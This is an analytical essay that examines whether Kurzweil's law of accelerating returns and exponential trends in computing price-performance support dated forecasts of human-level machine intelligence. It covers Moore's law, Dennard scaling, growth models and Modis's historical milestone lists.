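# Accelerating returns and exponential trends in computing: do they support forecasts of machine intelligence?

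## The argument and the terms it uses

Accelerating returns is the idea that technology improves at a rising rate because each generation of tools helps people build the next. The American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil named the idea and based a forecast on it. He argues that the cost of computing has fallen along a fairly regular curve for a century, so extending the curve shows roughly when machines will match human intelligence. He told O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that he had "consistently said 2029" for when this would happen. In remarks collected in *Ray Kurzweil*, on the website LifeArchitect, he says he arrived at that date in 1999 using the data on computing costs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) reasoned similarly in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, where he made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.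 He compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of hardware, then asked how the software might be developed.

Laid out in steps, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Technological progress accelerates, because it feeds on itself.
2. Computing is an instance. Its price-performance, meaning how much computation a fixed sum of money buys after inflation, has grown exponentially or faster for about a century.
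3. That growth will continue for long enough.
4. At a date one can calculate, an affordable machine will match the computing power of a human brain.
5. Once the hardware suffices, the software of intelligence soon follows.

Therefore one can date the arrival of human-level machine intelligence, at least roughly.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, asserts all of the premises. He describes a feedback process in which people use the more capable methods of one stage to create the next, as when engineers use existing computers to design new ones. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that doubling times had shortened. He treats this record as one example of a general process, and therefore writes that we can "confidently predict its continuation", although he expected the shrinking of transistors to end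 by 2019. He estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result is 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, which he expected $1,000 to buy around 2023 (or, in another passage, around 2020). He calls this hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and expects the software to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its methods.

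The argument uses the general claim about technology to justify extending the past trend in computing prices, which would otherwise be a guess. Someone with another reason to trust the trend, such as knowledge of what chip makers are developing, could drop the general claim and keep the rest. The step from hardware to software is harder to replace, and it is the only later step not supported by arithmetic. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction of the argument in his 2005 book, notes that Kurzweil describes understanding of the brain as growing exponentially, with scanning resolution and databases doubling about once a year. But he never compares that growth, in years, with the growth of hardware, so it is unclear whether the software would arrive within the six to nine years his dates allow.

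### Five kinds of growth

In these forecasts "exponential" has an exact meaning, though people often use it to mean "very fast". The forecasts depend a good deal on which curve a quantity follows. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sorts the curves by how the speed at which a quantity, A, grows depends on its current size.

If a quantity A gains the same amount every year, growth is linear. If the rate of gain is proportional to A itself, growth is exponential, and A keeps doubling in the same length of time. If the rate is proportional to A times its own logarithm, growth is double exponential, and the percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially. If the rate is proportional to any power of A above one, such as A squared, growth is hyperbolic and would reach infinity at a finite date. An S-curve, or logistic curve, begins almost exponentially,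 but a braking term grows with A until A levels off at a ceiling.

In the table every quantity starts at 1 and reaches 2 after two years.

| Growth | Rate of gain proportional to | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | a constant | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| S-curve with ceiling 20 | A × (1 − A/20) | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 10.2 |
| Exponential | A | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
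| Double exponential | A × log(2A) | 1 | 2 | 3.6 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 |
| Hyperbolic | A² | 1 | 2 | 4 | infinite | – | – |

(The logarithm includes the 2 only so that the curve can start from 1, where log A is zero.) At year 3 the S-curve and the exponential still agree to one decimal place, so a forecaster with slightly noisy data could not tell then which one the quantity was following.

The doubling times explain why a double exponential stays finite and a hyperbola does not. In the hyperbolic row, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next half a year, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Ord finds the same doubling times in a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, where AI researchers run on the computers they are improving, so each doubling of speed halves the wait for the next. In the double exponential row, the doublings take 2 years, then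 about 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6. These intervals also shrink, but slowly enough that their sum grows without limit, so the value is finite in every future year.

Kurzweil forecasts double exponential growth. He calls the coming period of very fast change "the Singularity", a word that implies infinity in mathematics, but he says that the growth rates stay finite. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of the term and puts Kurzweil's under accelerating change. Infinite progress in finite time is a separate meaning on the list, with few if any defenders. It is therefore a mistake to reject Kurzweil's forecast because infinite growth is physically impossible, though the forecast may be wrong for other reasons.

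Ord adds that delay matters to any argument from feedback, because somebody has to design a better machine, build it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. If that cycle always takes at least some minimum time, growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however large each improvement is. A gain proportional to A squared produces a hyperbola when the feedback is instantaneous, but only a double exponential when it comes at fixed intervals.

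### Logarithmic charts and growth rates

Authors usually plot these trends on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances up the page stand for equal ratios. The step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Suppose A starts at A₀ and doubles every D years. Then after t years

A = A₀ × 2<sup>t/D</sup>, and so log₁₀ A = log₁₀ A₀ + (0.301/D) × t.

The second equation describes a straight line with slope 0.301/D. A straight line has a constant slope, so D, the doubling time, is constant too. A line that bends upward means doubling times are getting shorter, and one that flattens means they are getting longer. Kurzweil reports that the line for his 49 machines bends upward, and his case for a double exponential starts from that bend.

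Authors express the same growth in different ways. Some give a doubling time, D, in years. Others give the factor by which the quantity multiplies each year, 2<sup>1/D</sup>. Economists and statisticians often prefer a natural-log rate, 0.693/D, and AI researchers tend to count orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, 0.301/D.

| Doubling time | Factor per year | Natural-log rate | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to grow tenfold |
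|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 1.5 years | 1.59 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 2 years | 1.41 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 6.6 |
| 3 years | 1.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 10.0 |

Different ways of stating a rate of change are easy to confuse. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), a post on a software blog, fits two curves to the energy a transistor uses per switch, e<sup>−0.52 × year</sup> and a slower e<sup>−0.22 × year</sup>. Since e<sup>−0.52</sup> is about 0.59, the first means a fall of 41% a year, not 52%, or a halving every 1.3 years. The second means a fall of 20% a year, or a halving every 3.2 years. The percentage also depends on whether price or performance is measured. When price-performance doubles in two years, it rises by 41% a year while the price of a given computation falls by 29% a year.

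Small differences in doubling time have large effects over the decades a forecast covers. In twenty years, a quantity grows by a factor of about a million if it doubles every year, about a thousand if it doubles every two years, and about a hundred if it doubles every three. Kurzweil argues that even if his estimate of the brain's computing power is wrong by orders of magnitude, the date moves by relatively few years. This is fair at the one-year doubling time he saw in 2001, when each factor of ten in the estimate moves the date by 3.3 years. At a three-year doubling time, each factor of ten moves it by a decade, and uncertainty about the brain makes the date much less reliable.

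### Moore's law, Dennard scaling and price-performance

Moore's law is the best-known trend in computing, and people often use its name for trends it does not describe. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965) asked how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but more complex circuits fail more often in manufacture, so beyond a certain number the cost per component rises. In 1965, the number that minimized this cost was about 50. It had roughly doubled each year, and Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975.

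Moore had drawn his line through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In 1975, by then at Intel, he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. The industry adopted the law as a target, and engineers worked to keep it true. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) reports that transistor counts have doubled about every two years for more than half a century.

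Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip. It doesn't cover how fast the transistors switch or how much computation a buyer gets for the money. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom uses the name for the growth of computer speed, but correctly adds that the original law was about density, which had closely tracked processing power.

It tracked so well partly because of Dennard scaling, a set of rules for making transistors smaller. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) reduced every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by the same factor. They also raised the doping, the concentration of added atoms that sets the silicon's electrical behavior, by that factor. They built transistors at two scales, a factor of five apart, and the electrical measurements matched closely after rescaling.

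A transistor's power consumption is roughly its capacitance (the charge it must move per volt) times the square of the voltage times the switching frequency. If the transistor's dimensions and voltage all shrink by a factor of 1.4, its capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and the square of the voltage by a factor of 2, while the frequency can rise by a factor of 1.4, so it uses half as much power. It also takes up half the area, so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors, running 1.4 times as fast, without getting hotter.

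This stopped working when voltages approached one volt and the insulating layer inside the transistor became so thin, under about seven atoms, that current leaked through it. According to The Shape of Code, clock speeds stopped rising in 2007. Transistors kept shrinking, and designers used the extra ones to put several processors on a chip. Anyone who had treated Moore's law as a law about speed would have wrongly expected single processors to keep getting faster.

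The forecast needs a measure closer to what buyers care about. In STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), a transcript from Stanford, a speaker remarks that "Nobody buys transistors"; people buy computation and storage. Price-performance captures gains from better design, such as parallel processing, as well as from smaller parts. It also applies to machines built from relays or vacuum tubes, so Kurzweil can extend his chart back to before the transistor existed. It leaves out the effect of larger budgets. The world's fastest supercomputer improves partly because governments pay for bigger machines, so its record is a poor guide to how much computing $1,000 will buy.

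### What counts as human-level

Computation can be measured in single operations, but researchers have not agreed on a unit for intelligence. Ord notes that AI researchers instead test many separate capabilities. Whether a forecast of "human-level" machines comes true therefore depends on which capabilities the forecaster includes in the definition.

In 2001 Kurzweil defined intelligence broadly, including musical and artistic aptitude, creativity, moving physically through the world and responding appropriately to emotion. In the 2005 book, as AI Impacts reads it, the milestone for the end of the 2020s is passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Kurzweil has a bet on this against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. *Why I Think I Will Win* (Kapor, 2002) describes a test in which judges exchange text messages with a computer and a person,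 and the computer has to communicate at least as competently as a person would. A machine could win Kurzweil that bet without being able to move through the physical world, which his 2001 definition seems to require. Another common definition of human-level machine intelligence, the ability to do the full range of intellectual work that people do, requires much more than conversation but does not require a body.

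Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, 2045, is a separate forecast. AI Impacts traces it to the point when the computing power produced each year would be a billion times that of all human brains combined. Its researchers could not see why the threshold should be a billion, or why the much smaller quantities Kurzweil expected in the early 2030s would not already be disruptive.

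## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

### Where the idea came from

Several people connected accelerating technology with a break in human history before Kurzweil did. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with the computing pioneer John von Neumann about how technical progress kept speeding up and seemed to approach "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not go on as before. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a possible cause of such acceleration. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Sandberg quotes von Neumann and Good at the start of his survey.

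According to the encyclopedia article *Accelerating change*, the roboticist Hans Moravec extended Moore's law in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, both back to machines older than the integrated circuit and forward to technologies nobody had built. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, delivered at a symposium sponsored by NASA, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman machines within thirty years. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, Vinge argued that people outpace natural selection because they can try things out in their heads first, and that machines running such trials much faster would outpace people in turn.

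Good and Vinge think the feedback becomes powerful once machines do the designing. Kurzweil thinks it has been at work since life began, first through biology and then through tools. On his view, old calculators and vacuum-tube computers are evidence about it. If the feedback instead starts with superhuman machines, the history of technology provides little evidence about it, as Sandberg says of intelligence explosions.

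### What the law states

Kurzweil framed the law in terms of order and chaos in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He argued that as the order in an evolutionary process increases, the time between its important events shrinks. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein found this claim more startling than the book's forecasts about computers, because it makes the speed of change independent of any particular material or invention. He thought that if someone could formalize the law, it would change how people should think about technology.

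Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, defines "order" as information that fits a purpose, which for living things is survival. Doubling the length of a recording of radiation from space adds data but no order. A program for choosing stocks has more order if it makes more money, even if it is shorter. The definition is sensible, but it gives no common unit for adding the order in a stock-picking program to the order in a genome, so nobody can check whether order in general grows exponentially. In practice, Kurzweil measures particular "returns", such as speed or cost.

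Kurzweil states the law more fully in his 2001 essay, where he adds two claims to the feedback between one generation of tools and the next. First, as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, which he says makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially. Second, when one technical approach, or paradigm, reaches its limits, engineers turn to another, and growth continues.

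Exponential growth usually ends when a resource runs out. Kurzweil's example is rabbits in Australia, which multiply until food and space run short. He argues that an evolutionary process draws on two resources that are "relatively unbounded": its own growing order, since each stage supplies better tools to the next, and the disorder around it, which supplies variety to select from. That variety comes from mutations in biology, and from human ingenuity and changing markets in technology. *Information Technology Symposium* says that if everything became ordered, no variety would remain and the process would break down. Kurzweil also accepts that matter and energy put a final limit on computing, but he does not expect it to matter for a couple of centuries.

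His reply is more convincing for ideas than for the resources needed to produce them. Sandberg points out that nothing can expand into space faster than light, so the volume within reach grows only as the cube of time, and any growth that needs material resources must eventually slow to match. Knowledge has no such obvious limit, though it would have one if the universe contained a finite number of useful facts. Progress in computing needs knowledge, but it also needs engineers, factories and electricity, which are limited in the same way as the rabbits' grass.

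In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess raises a different objection. He starts from Kurzweil's claim that the whole twentieth century's progress would fit into twenty years at the pace of the year 2000. The same amount would then take fourteen years, then seven, "and so on", which Bess considers absurd. If the intervals kept halving forever, progress would become infinite by a finite date. But under Kurzweil's stated assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade, successive portions of twenty years' progress at the 2000 rate take about 12.5 years, then 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4. The sum of these intervals has no limit. Bess's argument that exponential growth can't be sustained in practice is stronger.

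### Successive paradigms

Kurzweil agrees that any single approach follows an S-curve, and he includes Moore's law in this. He counts five paradigms in computing so far: electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. He argues that the growth of computing as a whole is a series of such curves, each starting as the one before it flattens.

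In the 2004 piece, Kurzweil explains why a successor should be ready in time. As an approach matures, he writes, pressure builds and research money moves into alternatives, and usually one of them already serves a small market. In the 1950s, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could not make them smaller and still hold a vacuum. By then, around 1960, transistors had a strong market in portable radios.

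This is a plausible account of why there tends to be a successor, but it doesn't explain why the successors should produce exponential growth. Suppose each approach multiplies performance by 100 before it levels off. If a new one takes over every twenty years, performance grows tenfold per decade, which is exponential. If the waits keep doubling, from 20 years to 40 to 80, performance grows only as a power of time. If each approach instead adds a fixed amount at regular intervals, growth is linear. The double exponential that Kurzweil forecasts requires each new approach to bring a larger multiple than the last or arrive sooner. His forecast therefore depends on the size and timing of each improvement, and a niche market doesn't guarantee either. Meyer and Vallée, whose 1975 work Sandberg describes, also modelled long-run growth as a combination of small S-curves, in fields from power to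 typesetting, but thought the total was probably hyperbolic.

The evidence in computing consists of only four replacements, and Kurzweil chose a technology that had kept improving. Airliners, by contrast, more or less stopped getting faster after jets replaced propellers. The boundaries between paradigms are also loose. When clock speeds stalled, designers put several processors on a chip, which could be called a new paradigm or a late stage of the integrated circuit. If any source of improvement can count as a paradigm, then a successor can always be found wherever improvement has continued.

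The claim is easier to test when the forecaster names the successor in advance, as Kurzweil did. In 2001 he thought it "obvious" that computing would move into three dimensions once flat chips reached their limit, perhaps with circuits made of carbon nanotubes. In *celebrating*, a set of essays reissued for the fifteenth anniversary of his 2005 book, Kurzweil (2020) still names massively parallel, three-dimensional computing as the sixth paradigm.

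### What the 2024 book kept and changed

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil narrows the law to information technologies, which he says become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. He keeps his dates of 2029 and 2045, and he still expects the law to outlast the transistor.

The curve changed, though. In 2001 it bent upward on his logarithmic chart, and he put the current doubling time at one year, a figure he reprinted as late as 2020. In the 2024 book the line is "roughly straight", and computing power per dollar doubles about every sixteen months. This matches his claim that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, which is 13.5 doublings, or eighteen years at sixteen months each. The comparison between the charts is rough because they cover different sets of machines, the newer one starting with programmable computers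 in 1939. Still, double exponential growth would have brought the doubling time below a year by then, but it lengthened instead.

Kurzweil nonetheless writes that we have entered the "sharply steepening part" of the exponential curve. An exponential has no such part, because its percentage growth is the same everywhere, and the point where it seems to turn upward on an ordinary chart depends on the scale of the vertical axis. Each doubling now adds far more computing than all the early ones together, but this was equally true of every earlier doubling.

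### The mathematical model

The 2001 essay includes a small model of how the feedback works. Kurzweil uses V for the computing speed that a fixed sum buys and W for "world knowledge" about building computers. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed:

V = C₁ × W

W = C₂ × ∫ V dt, which means dW/dt = C₂ × V

Putting C₁ × W in place of V gives dW/dt = k × W, where k = C₁ × C₂, so growth is exponential:

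W = W₀ × e<sup>kt</sup>

Here W₀ is the knowledge at the start, which must be greater than zero. If knowledge were only what computers had produced since time zero, as the integral implies, there would never be any, because building computers takes knowledge and, in the model, only computers produce it. Somebody outside the model has to supply the first designs. The equations leave out human researchers, which is odd because people did nearly all the designing during the century in question.

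So far the doubling time is constant, at 0.693/k years. To get shrinking doubling times, Kurzweil adds N, the money spent on computation, and assumes that it grows at a steady exponential rate g, so that N = N₀ × e<sup>gt</sup>. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to all the computing in use, which is N times V:

dW/dt = k × N × W

Dividing both sides by W shows that the growth rate of knowledge at any moment is k × N₀ × e<sup>gt</sup>, which itself rises exponentially. Adding up that growth rate from time 0 to time t gives the logarithm of W/W₀, and so

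W = W₀ × exp[(kN₀/g) × (e<sup>gt</sup> − 1)]

This is a true double exponential, with doubling times that halve every 0.693/g years.

In 2001 Kurzweil printed a different solution for W, which contains the term (C₃<sup>C₆t</sup>)<sup>C₇t</sup>. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this equals C₃<sup>C₆C₇t²</sup>. The exponent grows only as t², so the growth rate rises linearly. This formula does not solve the equations he wrote down, though it would be correct if spending started from zero and rose by the same amount every year. Sandberg repeats the error, calling exp(Ct²) a double exponential. Kurzweil gives a correct double exponential solution in "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited", the appendix to his 2005 book.

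The two curves are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose both multiply a quantity by ten in the first decade, and the growth rate of the double exponential doubles every decade. After forty years, the double exponential has multiplied the quantity by 10<sup>15</sup> and the t-squared curve by 10<sup>16</sup>. After a hundred years, the factors are 10<sup>1023</sup> and 10<sup>100</sup>.

The slip did not affect Kurzweil's dates, which he took from a separate curve, a true double exponential fitted to data on historical machines. The dates therefore depend on that fit, and the model serves only to explain why the curve should have that shape and keep it.

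### How much depends on the returns to knowledge

As an explanation the model depends on the assumption that V is proportional to W. This means constant returns: twice the knowledge makes computers twice as good, and they then add knowledge twice as fast. Other returns are possible. With spending held fixed, one can write

dW/dt = k × W<sup>a</sup>

where a is 1 for constant returns. If a is below 1, doubling the stock of knowledge less than doubles the pace of discovery. If a is above 1, it more than doubles it. Starting from W = 1, the solution for any a other than 1 is

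W = [1 + (1 − a) × kt]<sup>1/(1−a)</sup>

When a is below 1, W grows only as a power of time. With a = 0.5, for instance, it grows roughly as t squared. When a is above 1, the term in brackets shrinks to zero at a finite date, t = 1/((a − 1) × k), and W becomes infinite. In the table, knowledge always starts at 1 and grows at first by 10% a year (k = 0.1).

| Returns (a) | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
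|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 12 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 1.5 | 4 | infinite | – | – |

After ten years, the three middle rows are within about 10% of one another. After a century, the gain is a thousandfold, 22,000-fold or infinite, depending on a difference of a tenth in a quantity nobody has measured directly.

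Kurzweil calls constant returns a "conservative" assumption, because innovations multiply one another's effects. If a more efficient circuit and a better way of scheduling instructions each make a computer faster by some factor, using both makes it faster by the product of the two factors. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked out what follows if every addition to knowledge (W) multiplies computing speed (V) in this way, so that V = e<sup>W</sup>. If computers alone produce the knowledge, speed becomes infinite at a finite date. If people and computers both contribute, speed appears to grow exponentially for a long time before it too becomes infinite.

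Moravec's simplest case is more damaging to Kurzweil's argument. In this case, a fixed number of people, with no help from computers, add to knowledge at a steady pace, so W rises in a straight line and V = e<sup>W</sup> rises exponentially. The result is an ordinary Moore's law without feedback. Kurzweil's model produces the same curve from computers that improve themselves with constant returns. An exponential record in the past therefore can't show by itself that technological progress speeds up further progress, and the two explanations lead to very different futures once computers begin to do research.

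Moravec went on to call V = e<sup>W</sup> "surely too optimistic". Some discoveries make others obsolete or weaken their effect, and searching a larger body of knowledge may take more computation. Kurzweil leaves these effects out when he argues that his assumption is conservative. Multiplying effects are a reason to set a above 1, while obsolescence and harder searches are reasons to set it lower. Without measurements, we can't tell which are stronger.

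The returns alone can produce Kurzweil's double exponential only if they fall in a narrow range. Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that a rate of gain of W × (1 + log W) produces one. Just squaring the logarithm, however, makes W reach infinity at a finite date.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil adopts the version with a plain logarithm and justifies it by a network effect. If the internet doubles in size, he argues, its value to him rises but doesn't double, so the value of a network with n members is proportional to n × log n. That may be true of users, but he gives no evidence that knowledge about building computers behaves in the same way. His other reasons are that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and that the data fit a double exponential. He is choosing the returns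 that reproduce the trend, which is a legitimate way to describe it but adds no independent reason to expect it to continue.

Some economists have also used plausibility to choose the exponent a. Sandberg discusses some who require that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and never have been zero at a finite date in the past. Only a = 1 meets both requirements. He objects that a model doesn't have to hold for all time to be useful. Newton's theory of gravity also produces infinities, and physicists take them as a sign that the theory stops applying there.

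### Spending in the model

Kurzweil writes that people spend more on computing because it has become more cost-effective, but in his equations spending grows at the fixed rate g regardless of knowledge. Sandberg asks why knowledge should not also raise spending, for example by enriching the economy. If spending N rises in proportion to any positive power b of knowledge W, then dW/dt is proportional to W<sup>1+b</sup>. Growth is then hyperbolic because the exponent is above 1. So the feedback Kurzweil describes, combined with his constant returns, leads to the infinite growth he rejects.

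The model also fits Kurzweil's own figures badly. Its growth rate is k × N, so the growth rate should rise in proportion to spending. He reports that doubling times fell from three years in 1910–1950 to one year around 2001, so the growth rate tripled, and spending should have tripled too. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* puts the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year, which would imply more than 300 billion dollars a year in the decades before 1950, when there were hardly any electronic computers. Spending must have grown far more than threefold, so the growth rate rose less than the model predicts. Returns were therefore diminishing, unless a shrinking share of the money went into anything that produced knowledge.

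Diminishing returns still allow exponential growth if spending keeps rising. With a below 1 and spending growing at rate g, the growth rate of W is k × N × W<sup>a−1</sup>. This rate stays constant only if W<sup>1−a</sup> grows as fast as N, which means W grows at the rate g/(1 − a). With a = 0.5 and spending up 10% a year, knowledge grows by 20% a year indefinitely (both as natural-log rates). If spending levels off, knowledge grows only as a power of time. In Kurzweil's version, which has constant returns, knowledge would still grow exponentially with flat spending. Anyone extrapolating the trend therefore needs to know how much of the past growth came from larger budgets.

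### Whether it is a law

Kurzweil rejects the view of Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, that Moore's law is just a set of industry expectations and goals. He regards it as one result of a deeper evolutionary process. A law in physics usually relates measurable quantities under stated conditions. Kurzweil's general law would be more accurately called a generalization, because it doesn't specify a rate, a unit for order or a time by which a new paradigm must appear. He can treat a slowdown as the interval between two paradigms, and in the 2005 appendix he describes recessions, including the Great Depression, as weak cycles around a trend to which the economy returns.

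More specific versions of the law can be refuted, however. If growth is double exponential, doubling times must keep getting shorter, so a few decades of steady or lengthening ones would refute that version. Kurzweil's own figure of sixteen months already counts against it. He presents the straight line of 2024 as evidence for the law, as he did the upward bend of 2001, but if both shapes confirm the law, a forecaster can't use it to predict which will occur. If returns to knowledge are constant, growth should speed up whenever spending rises, so steady growth despite soaring budgets would count against that version. The claim about paradigms would be in doubt if an approach leveled off and nothing in commercial use, even in a small market, could replace it.

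The weakest version of the law is only that computing will keep getting exponentially cheaper at some rate. A long slowdown would refute it. If the rate is known, the argument for when machine intelligence will arrive requires little more than this version.

In *Information Technology and the Future of Economic Growth*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) built a growth model in which rapid improvement in information technology eventually makes the whole economy grow faster and faster. Whether this happens depends mainly on how easily information can replace conventional inputs to production. He derived several tests of whether the economy was rapidly approaching this accelerating growth, and the results suggested that it was not. They do not contradict the falling price of computation, but they are evidence against the bolder claim that acceleration in computing has already spread to everything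 else.

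## Does technological change as a whole accelerate?

Few people doubt that technology changes faster now than it did in the Stone Age. The first premise of Kurzweil's argument is the more exact claim that technology in general, not only computing, accelerates regularly enough for a forecaster to extrapolate the trend. His broadest evidence is a set of charts of historical milestones in his 2005 book.

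### How the milestone charts work

Such a chart is based on a list of turning points, running from early life through stone tools, farming and printing to the internet. It plots the gap in years between each event and the next against how long ago the event happened, with both axes logarithmic. Farming, for example, began about 11,000 years ago, and the next entry, the wheel and writing, dates from about 4,900 years ago, so the gap is about 6,100 years. Kurzweil's points fall along a nearly straight line, from gaps of billions of years down to gaps of decades.

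A list can produce that line even if the true pace never changed. Suppose that people have made exactly one major invention per century for the past 6,400 years. A complete list would give a flat line, because the next invention always comes 100 years later. But suppose a historian has room for only seven, and covers recent times more fully than remote ones:

| Years before the present | Years to the next listed invention | Inventions left out in between |
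|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 3,200 | 31 |
| 3,200 | 1,600 | 15 |
| 1,600 | 800 | 7 |
| 800 | 400 | 3 |
| 400 | 200 | 1 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | – | – |

The gap between each event and the next is always half the first event's age, so the points lie on a straight line. The gaps also shrink toward zero as the list approaches the historian's own date, so someone who made such a list in the year 1000 would have concluded that history was about to reach a climax.

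Historians have ordinary reasons to favor recent events, which left more records and have effects that are easier to see. They also tend to group remote developments together. Farming took thousands of years to develop and counts as one event, while the telephone and the airplane can count as two.

### Do independent lists settle it?

The usual reply to the objection that the choice of events could be biased is that many authors, working separately, have produced lists with the same pattern. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, traces one of Kurzweil's charts to the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis. Critics had raised the objection against Modis's first list, which came from a brainstorming session with colleagues. So Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, collected 13 lists with 302 dates in all. They included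 Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which fits the history of the universe into one year, and lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. Modis found that the lists agreed well.

This makes it unlikely that one author arranged the events to suit a theory. It doesn't remove a bias that all the authors share, since anyone writing around 2000 would tend to know more about 1900 than about 19,000 BC. The lists are also least independent for recent milestones, which affect the forecast most. Of the 12 lists by other people, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and Modis thought its calendar format distorted the dates. Modis supplied most of the recent milestones himself.

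Modis then sorted the dates into time buckets that grow longer by a constant ratio going back in time. He chose the buckets so that each would catch one cluster of events, and took the peaks of the clusters as his 28 "canonical" milestones. He says the clusters were visible before he chose the buckets, but taking one milestone per bucket still tends to produce the spacing in the table above. Many of his dates roughly halve from one to the next: 4 billion years ago, then 2 billion, then 1 billion, and more recently 100 years ago, then 50.

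The buckets can't be the whole explanation, because the Russian physicist Alexander Panov found a similar pattern without them. Korotayev compared the sources behind Panov's list and Modis's and found none in common. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match. Korotayev takes the similar spacing of such different lists as evidence of a real regularity. But the spacing could also come from how people choose events, if they disagree about which ones matter but all include fewer from the more distant past.

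### Modis's forecast of a slowdown

Modis drew the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil from the same dates. He wanted to measure how much complexity each milestone added to the world, but complexity has no agreed unit. So he defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. If all the milestones are equally important, then

complexity added = constant ÷ years to the next milestone.

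Complexity in this sense means how closely the milestones follow one another. Modis fitted two curves to it, an exponential and a bell-shaped curve that describes the rate of logistic growth, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. He preferred the logistic because it fitted better, with a "confidence level" of 70% against 30% for the exponential. This is weak evidence against the exponential. On the usual reading of that statistic, even if the exponential were correct, random error would produce a fit at least as poor about 30% of the time, so the data don't rule it out.

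The forecasts differ sharply, however. Modis's last milestone, the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, dates from 1995. The exponential curve puts the next three in 2008, 2015 and 2018, after gaps of 13.4, 6.3 and 3.0 years, while the logistic curve puts the next one around 2033, after a gap of 38 years. About two decades later, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, Modis checked the forecasts. He saw none of the three milestones the exponential trend required and concluded that there was no need for the idea of a Singularity.

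The failed forecast implied hyperbolic growth in calendar time, which is more extreme than exponential growth. Each gap between milestones on that curve is a little under half the one before, so all the remaining gaps add up to about 25 years, and infinitely many milestones would have occurred by about 2020. The forecast's failure is evidence against extending the straight line on the milestone chart, but not against ordinary exponential growth, or even the double exponential growth that Kurzweil forecasts for computing.

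### Is AI a milestone?

The update forecast nothing comparable before 2033. Then conversational AI systems spread from late 2022, and Modis added AI to the list, dated 2023. That is 28 years after the internet, ten years earlier than the logistic curve had implied and much later than the exponential curve had implied.

He also refitted the curve using only the human milestones since the domestication of fire. Modis (2023), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, expected AI to add somewhat less complexity than the internet. Two years later he called the two comparable, and Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, expects AI to add more. These are judgments rather than measurements, because under his formula nobody can calculate what AI adds until the next milestone arrives, which he now expects around 2050.

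His latest dates don't yet show a slowdown. The gaps after the industrial revolution are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so the most recent is the shortest. The fitted curve peaks between the internet and AI, beyond the last milestone whose gap he can measure, so the decline is entirely a forecast.

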